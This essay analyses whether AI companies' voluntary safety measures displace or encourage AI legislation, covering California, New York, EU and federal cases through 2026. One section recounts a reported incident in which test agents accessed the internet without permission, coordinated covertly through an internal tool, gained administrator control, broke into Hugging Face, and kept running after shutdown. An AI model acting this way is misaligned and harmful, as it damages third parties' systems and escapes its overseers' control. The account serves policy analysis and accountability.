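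The most natural objection is that failure isn't certain, because safety methods may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and perfect safety requires much more precision than doing damage does. They add that even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger might outpace safety for a while, and by then the system could be extremely powerful. These are reasons to doubt that any safeguard will work forever, but they don't show that a serious failure is certain. The argument is much weaker if good safety work has a fair chance of preventing one.

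Another reply is to limit the damage from a fall. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures do this while also making a fall less likely, as handles fixed to the rock would. They are more sceptical of measures that only limit the damage, since these could also delay the fall until the system is more powerful. Whether AI safety work is more like chalk or handles depends on the method. For example, an emergency shutdown would be like a handle if it still worked on more powerful systems.

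The chalk argument also assumes that an early failure replaces a later one. A climber with a broken leg goes home, but an AI industry might repair the damage and continue, in which case people would suffer both failures. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city. Saving the village means that the first attack will be the larger one on the town, but it is still right to save the village if the other attacks will happen anyway. They reply that destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself. An early AI failure is valuable only if people respond to it in a similar way, for instance by passing a law. The argument therefore relies on the same political response as the case for letting warning signs happen.

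### How safety research could help a law pass

Safety researchers can reveal dangers without waiting for an accident. They run evaluations, which test whether a model is able or inclined to do something dangerous. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls them an "early warning system" for society. An evaluation showing that a model can break into a computer network provides much of the information that a real attack would, without anyone losing data. Even the September 2026 post acknowledges that demonstrating problems can increase awareness, though it raises the concern that labs would also fix some of them before they became dramatic.

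A test result may frighten legislators less than a real attack, but people also need researchers to explain what an attack means. A friend of the post's author lobbies politicians in Germany and reports that they are often shocked once he explains the Hugging Face incident in detail. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a warning sign has more political effect when someone with technical knowledge can explain it.

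The reader who replied to Trammell pointed out that research can also bring labs closer to agreement about the risk. Suppose each of five labs would release a system if it believed the chance of catastrophe was below 10%. The true chance is 20%, but the labs' estimates are 5%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 35%. The most optimistic lab will release the system even though the average estimate is correct. If better evidence narrowed the estimates to between 15% and 25%, no lab would release it. In this case safety research makes labs more cautious, which is the opposite of risk compensation.

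Many laws also depend on measurement. A government can't sensibly ban models that help people make biological weapons unless it has a way to find out which models do. Guest and colleagues want outside auditors to assess high-risk systems and regulators to look for faults that a system might hide. The methods for both come from technical research. A poor test could do harm, however, as the official test for low-tar cigarettes did when companies designed products to pass it. Labs would have the same incentive, so whoever sets the tests should be free to change them when models do well for the wrong reasons.

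Safety research can also make compliance easier, for instance by cutting the delay that a required test causes from six months to two weeks. Faster tests would reduce the disadvantage to careful labs even without a law. The benefit isn't automatic, since labs may use the time they save to build more capable systems. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that lowering the price of the resources developers need increases safety in several scenarios, but not all.

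The ways safety research can help a law differ in how much they depend on politics. Better evidence of danger can change what voters and legislators want, while a good test mostly makes it possible to write and enforce a law they already want. Lower compliance costs help mainly by weakening labs' opposition. None of this helps if the research stays inside a company that has no reason to share bad news.

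## Voluntary AI safety measures and AI legislation

Since 2023 the largest AI companies have publicly promised to apply safety research to their own models, for example by testing for dangerous abilities before release. We would expect legislators to treat these promises as a reason not to regulate if partial fixes displace regulation, but to turn them into law if partial fixes lead to regulation. Legislators have done both, sometimes in the same dispute.

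### From promises to safety frameworks

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to have experts probe their models for weaknesses before release, protect the models from theft and share information about risks. They intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, so at least on paper the commitments weren't a substitute for a law.

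At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries each promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks they considered intolerable and how they would test for them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep those risks below their own limits.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks of this kind. Typically, the company chooses a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests each new model. If a model crosses the threshold, the company adds stronger safeguards. But the company runs the test itself and can change either the test or the threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

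Some of the promises spread and others lapsed. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites a former White House adviser who said that the G7 group of rich democracies had "built heavily upon" the White House commitments in its 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, leading companies also signed a pledge to limit AI's risks to elections. It expired at the end of that year, and nobody tried to replace it at the next conference. If a pledge like that had displaced a law, voters would have had neither the pledge nor the law once it expired.

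### SB 1047: the same promises on both sides

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener on the largest AI models. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

In a letter to Wiener opposing the bill, OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that national security and competition with China made AI safety a matter for the federal government. In support, it listed steps federal officials had already taken, including obtaining voluntary commitments from OpenAI and other labs. It said these commitments had "provided a valuable framework to standardize and formalize safety efforts". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) likewise called the bill premature and said it would duplicate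 federal efforts, although few of those efforts were binding.

Two former OpenAI employees who had resigned over safety drew the opposite conclusion from the same commitments. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that companies had already largely agreed to SB 1047's requirements, at the White House and in Seoul, and that the bill would add public proof that the companies were keeping their word and consequences if they weren't. They also pointed out that Congress had said it was unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation, and that it could override California's law if it ever did.

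Wiener used the companies' promises to argue for the bill. After the Senate passed it by 29 votes to 9, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener quoted him saying that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". According to Payment Expert (2024), he also noted that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill". A company that has publicly promised to test its models will find it hard to argue that testing is impractical, so it has to object to something else, such as which government should make the rules.

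Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. His veto message (Newsom, 2024) did not mention the companies' commitments. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used, and "could give the public a false sense of security". Critics of safety research use the same phrase about technical fixes, but Newsom applied it to a binding law. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

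The SB 1047 dispute is therefore good evidence that a company used voluntary measures to argue against a law, but poor evidence that the argument worked, because a veto message is a public justification and the governor may have had other reasons. He did cite one soft measure, the US AI Safety Institute's forthcoming guidance on national security risks. Within a year, much of the federal effort that the bill's opponents had pointed to was gone. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. His administration later renamed the institute and, as Kraus recounts, tasked it with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

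### Company practice becomes law

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported enough. In this case, legislators cited a voluntary practice as a reason to make it compulsory.

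OpenAI had proposed letting voluntary agreements substitute for compliance with state rules. In August 2025, it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law lets companies use an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, but signing a voluntary agreement doesn't exempt them.

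SB 53 covers only very large developers, so Newsom's objection to SB 1047's focus on size can't have been decisive. It probably mattered more that Wiener dropped SB 1047's demanding parts, including the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the audits. The remaining requirements were close to what careful companies already did.

A critic could argue that the voluntary frameworks limited SB 53 by giving legislators a respectable standard to adopt that was much weaker than the bill they had passed a year earlier. But the governor had vetoed that bill, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no law at all. SB 53 also strengthened the consequences for a company that ignores its own framework, which used to risk embarrassment and can now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

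New York's experience supports the ceiling argument better. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's SB 53 more closely, and the amended act lacks that prohibition. It is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects. For instance, it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Opponents of the act mostly complained about conflicting state rules, and they could point to SB 53 as a milder alternative. Another state's weaker law, itself modelled on voluntary practice, therefore displaced the ban on risky releases.

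In 2026 Illinois passed the country's first law requiring outside safety auditors, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, restoring a requirement that Wiener had given up in California. Policy sequencing predicts this kind of later strengthening, although here it happened in a different legislature.

### Self-regulation in Europe

The clearest attempt to use voluntary measures in place of a law came in Europe. In late 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Kraus reports that they argued in a joint paper for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could compete. Only 18 months earlier, France had proposed extending the act to cover these models.

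The three governments seem to have reversed their position to protect their companies, rather than out of confidence in safety measures. By then, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and French investors had backed Mistral, a promising French company. One of Mistral's co-founders, the former minister for digital affairs Cédric O, warned that the act "could kill Mistral". The governments seem to have offered self-regulation as an alternative after they had decided to protect their companies.

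The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, includes binding duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, but it still has to obey the act and show in some other way that it does. The code's safety chapter requires a framework much like those the companies promised in Seoul, so Europe turned a voluntary practice into a way of complying with a law.

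This makes OpenAI's request to California look less reasonable. In Europe, a regulator can act against a company that signs the code and then ignores it. If California had accepted the signature as proof of compliance, it would have relied on a foreign regulator to enforce the code.

### Overriding the states

Federal pre-emption means that a law passed by Congress overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state AI laws for ten years without putting federal rules in their place, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Supporters mainly argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow innovation and help China. Kraus notes that even Governor Jared Polis, who signed a major AI law in Colorado in 2024, later supported a federal moratorium.

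By 2026 the proposals offered something in exchange for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft from early June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard".

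According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override state laws that impose new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee in September.

Senators were discussing a stronger version, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat among them, said any deal must make developers work with government experts to test their models.

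The voluntary commitments played little part in the case for federal pre-emption of state laws. The state laws themselves seem to have mattered more, because companies that dislike following several sets of rules have a reason to accept one federal set. If Congress passes a strict national law, the modest state laws will have helped to bring it about, but a weak law that stops states from going further will be worse for safety than the state laws.

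| Dispute | Voluntary measures as a reason not to legislate | Voluntary measures written into law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI cited them; the governor's veto message did not | The bill would have made them binding | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | OpenAI wanted signatures on other agreements to count as compliance | Yes, the safety frameworks | Signed |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Not the main objection | Yes, on California's model | Signed after legislators agreed to weaken it |
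| EU AI Act, 2023–25 | France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation | Yes, through the code of practice | Adopted |
| Federal pre-emption, 2025–26 | Supporters mostly cited conflicting state laws | The FRONTIER Act would do so | Blocked in 2025; new bills pending in September 2026 |

The five cases in the table are not independent tests of policy displacement. Wiener wrote both California bills, and Newsom decided on both. New York copied California, and Congress is reacting to the states. The same few companies lobbied in every case. The table is therefore closer to one observation than five, and most of the results could have been different if two or three people had changed their minds.

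The table also covers only cases where somebody proposed a law. If voluntary commitments persuaded a legislator in another state not to draft a bill, the table would not show it. Other factors had a strong influence too. Kraus attributes the wider retreat from AI safety rules in 2025 mainly to the Trump administration, rivalry with China, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success. These cases can rule out the claim that voluntary measures reliably prevent legislation, but they can't show whether the laws would have been stricter without those measures.

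### A voluntary framework with export controls behind it

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that introduced a formally voluntary measure on advanced AI (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order requires officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

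Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and they work with officials to choose those partners. This section of the order states that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. Public access resumed on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI said it didn't want this sort of government access to become "the long-term default". The administration approved a wider release in early July.

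In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. He says officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He adds that other companies could hardly treat a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

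People with different politics reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Axios' *AI+ Government* described "a shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

The argument for calling this licensing is strong on the government's power but weaker on how regularly the government uses that power. The argument rests on one forced withdrawal, which lasted less than three weeks, and one limited release, which lasted about two weeks. No company has publicly tested the framework by refusing a request. An ordinary licence also comes with published criteria and a right of appeal. The government finished the framework in August but kept it secret, and Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, announced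 that the campaign group Protect Democracy was suing for information about it. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered.

This framework gave officials a way to use powers they already had, and the threat of those powers made companies cooperate, so it did not weaken the government's control over AI companies. It could still displace legislation in Congress, since a president who can already delay a model has less need for a law. The companies, however, may now have more reason to want one, because the Senate draft would let them go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model. They may prefer that to negotiating with officials under secret rules.

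### Did the Hugging Face incident change policy?

The argument that societies need warning signs got its best test so far in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for millions of developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a timeline based on OpenAI's disclosures.

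On 26 May an OpenAI team noticed an agent (a model working through a long task by itself) using the internet without permission, but didn't shut it down. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. About 1,200 agents had used an internal software tool as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, including passwords and ways to break into systems. OpenAI staff advised that the test could continue.

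Another alert, on 5 July, showed that agents had gained administrator control of the tool. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. Between 10 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models were responsible. It shut down the research models on 23 July, but on 29 July it found one still running.

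Nguyen and colleagues object to calling these agents "rogue". OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some of the tests, and its staff repeatedly decided to continue. This matters for policy because people who blame the models will probably want more alignment research, while those who blame the managers will want audits and legal liability.

On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure, a House member introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The FRONTIER Act appeared the same day, and one of its sponsors, Erin Houchin, said of the break-out: "This is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general later opened inquiries.

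But some of the most important changes had come before the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces that its Mythos model has powerful hacking abilities |
| 2 June | The President signs the order on access before release |
| 4 June | Roll Call reports on Obernolte and Trahan's draft |
| 12 June | The government applies export controls to Anthropic's models |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
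| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the "kill switch" bill |
| September | Reuters reports on the Senate draft |

The incident can't have caused the FRONTIER Act, since its sponsors had circulated a draft six weeks earlier. The incident may have helped them find votes or toughen the text. Its link to the Senate draft is also uncertain. Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, described that draft as a response to biological and nuclear risks, and he had cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

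The strongest action of the year, the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models, followed a company's announcement of what its own model could do rather than an attack. California, New York and the EU had also passed their laws without an incident on this scale. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". A visible failure can speed up political action, but legislators don't always need one, and good testing can cause some of the same alarm.

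The incident probably affected arguments about reporting most. If OpenAI had stopped the test after the June alert, Hugging Face would have been safe and the public might never have heard about the message board. On the warning-sign argument, that lack of public awareness is a drawback of good control. A duty to report near misses would remove much of that drawback, because people would learn of the danger without the attack. After the summer's failures, Mackenzie Arnold, managing director of the legal research group LawAI, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and that governments should make reporting mandatory.

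Herbosch (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the act already required the incident to be reported, and that OpenAI disclosed it to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch warns that companies may not have to report future incidents, so the rule may still need improvement.

### Why companies might want common rules

A 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn offers a reason why AI companies might sincerely call for regulation even when they lobby against particular bills. As UChicago Harris (2026) describes the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. Resources that a firm puts into speed can't go to safety. With more competitors, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

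The model also shows why a firm may keep racing even when it expects a net loss. Suppose a catastrophe would cost every firm $100 billion, whether or not it took part in the race (all numbers here are invented). Two firms are racing and the chance of catastrophe is 28%, so a third firm that stays out expects to lose $28 billion. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 30%, but the firm gets a one-in-three chance of a $15 billion prize if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss is then $26.5 billion, so it joins. A rule that applied to all three firms and cut the chance of catastrophe to 5% would reduce each firm's expected loss to about $0.25 billion, provided their chances of winning stayed the same.

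A firm in this position can support strict rules out of self-interest. The model also implies that one firm's promise to slow down can make its rivals slow down too, but only if they believe it. Rivals have little reason to believe a safety framework that the company can rewrite whenever a competitor gets ahead, but they would believe a law. This gives a careful company a reason to want its own voluntary framework made compulsory. Anthropic, for instance, concluded that SB 1047 was probably beneficial on balance after the bill was amended several times, and it endorsed SB 53.

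OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is harder to explain this way. As Saunders and Kokotajlo noted, the bill would have applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based, so it would also have bound most of OpenAI's main rivals. The company may have sincerely preferred federal rules, but that preference was also convenient because Congress was unwilling to act. The model shows that a firm could have good reasons to want regulation, but it doesn't measure how many firms do.

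The legislators behind the laws in California, New York and Illinois have jointly called for an industry-wide safety pact, so that companies act immediately "rather than continue racing while governments work to catch up". They evidently don't think another voluntary agreement would undermine their laws. But a pact among nearly all the leading companies would have the broad participation that Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found most likely to reduce demand for strict regulation.

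Other policies in the Chicago model have less obvious effects. Limiting computing power doesn't always help. When there are only a few competitors, extra resources may let them spend more on both safety and speed. A public project that put safety before speed could also lead private firms to be more careful.

### What the public thinks

Nobody appears to have published a survey experiment on whether news of AI companies' safety measures changes support for AI regulation. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of displacement among voters, and it would be cheap to run.

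Polls show that most Americans want AI to be regulated. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80% of adults favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The Pew Research Center found the same year that 58% worried more about the government not going far enough in regulating AI than about it going too far. Both surveys came after the companies made their commitments in 2023 and 2024, so the commitments clearly hadn't satisfied the public. But few respondents had probably heard of them, and the polls can't show what people would have thought if they had.

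In an experiment, researchers could tell one group that a single AI company has a safety framework, tell a second group that every leading company has one, and tell a third group nothing about companies' safety measures. They should then ask all three groups whether they support a law that makes the frameworks compulsory and, separately, whether they support a stricter law, such as one that requires companies to get a licence before releasing a model. Evidence from other industries suggests that learning about the frameworks could increase support for making them compulsory but reduce support for licensing. Researchers could miss both effects if they asked only about "regulation". They should also include legislative staff, who are more likely than voters to have read a company's safety framework and to have heard from its lobbyists.
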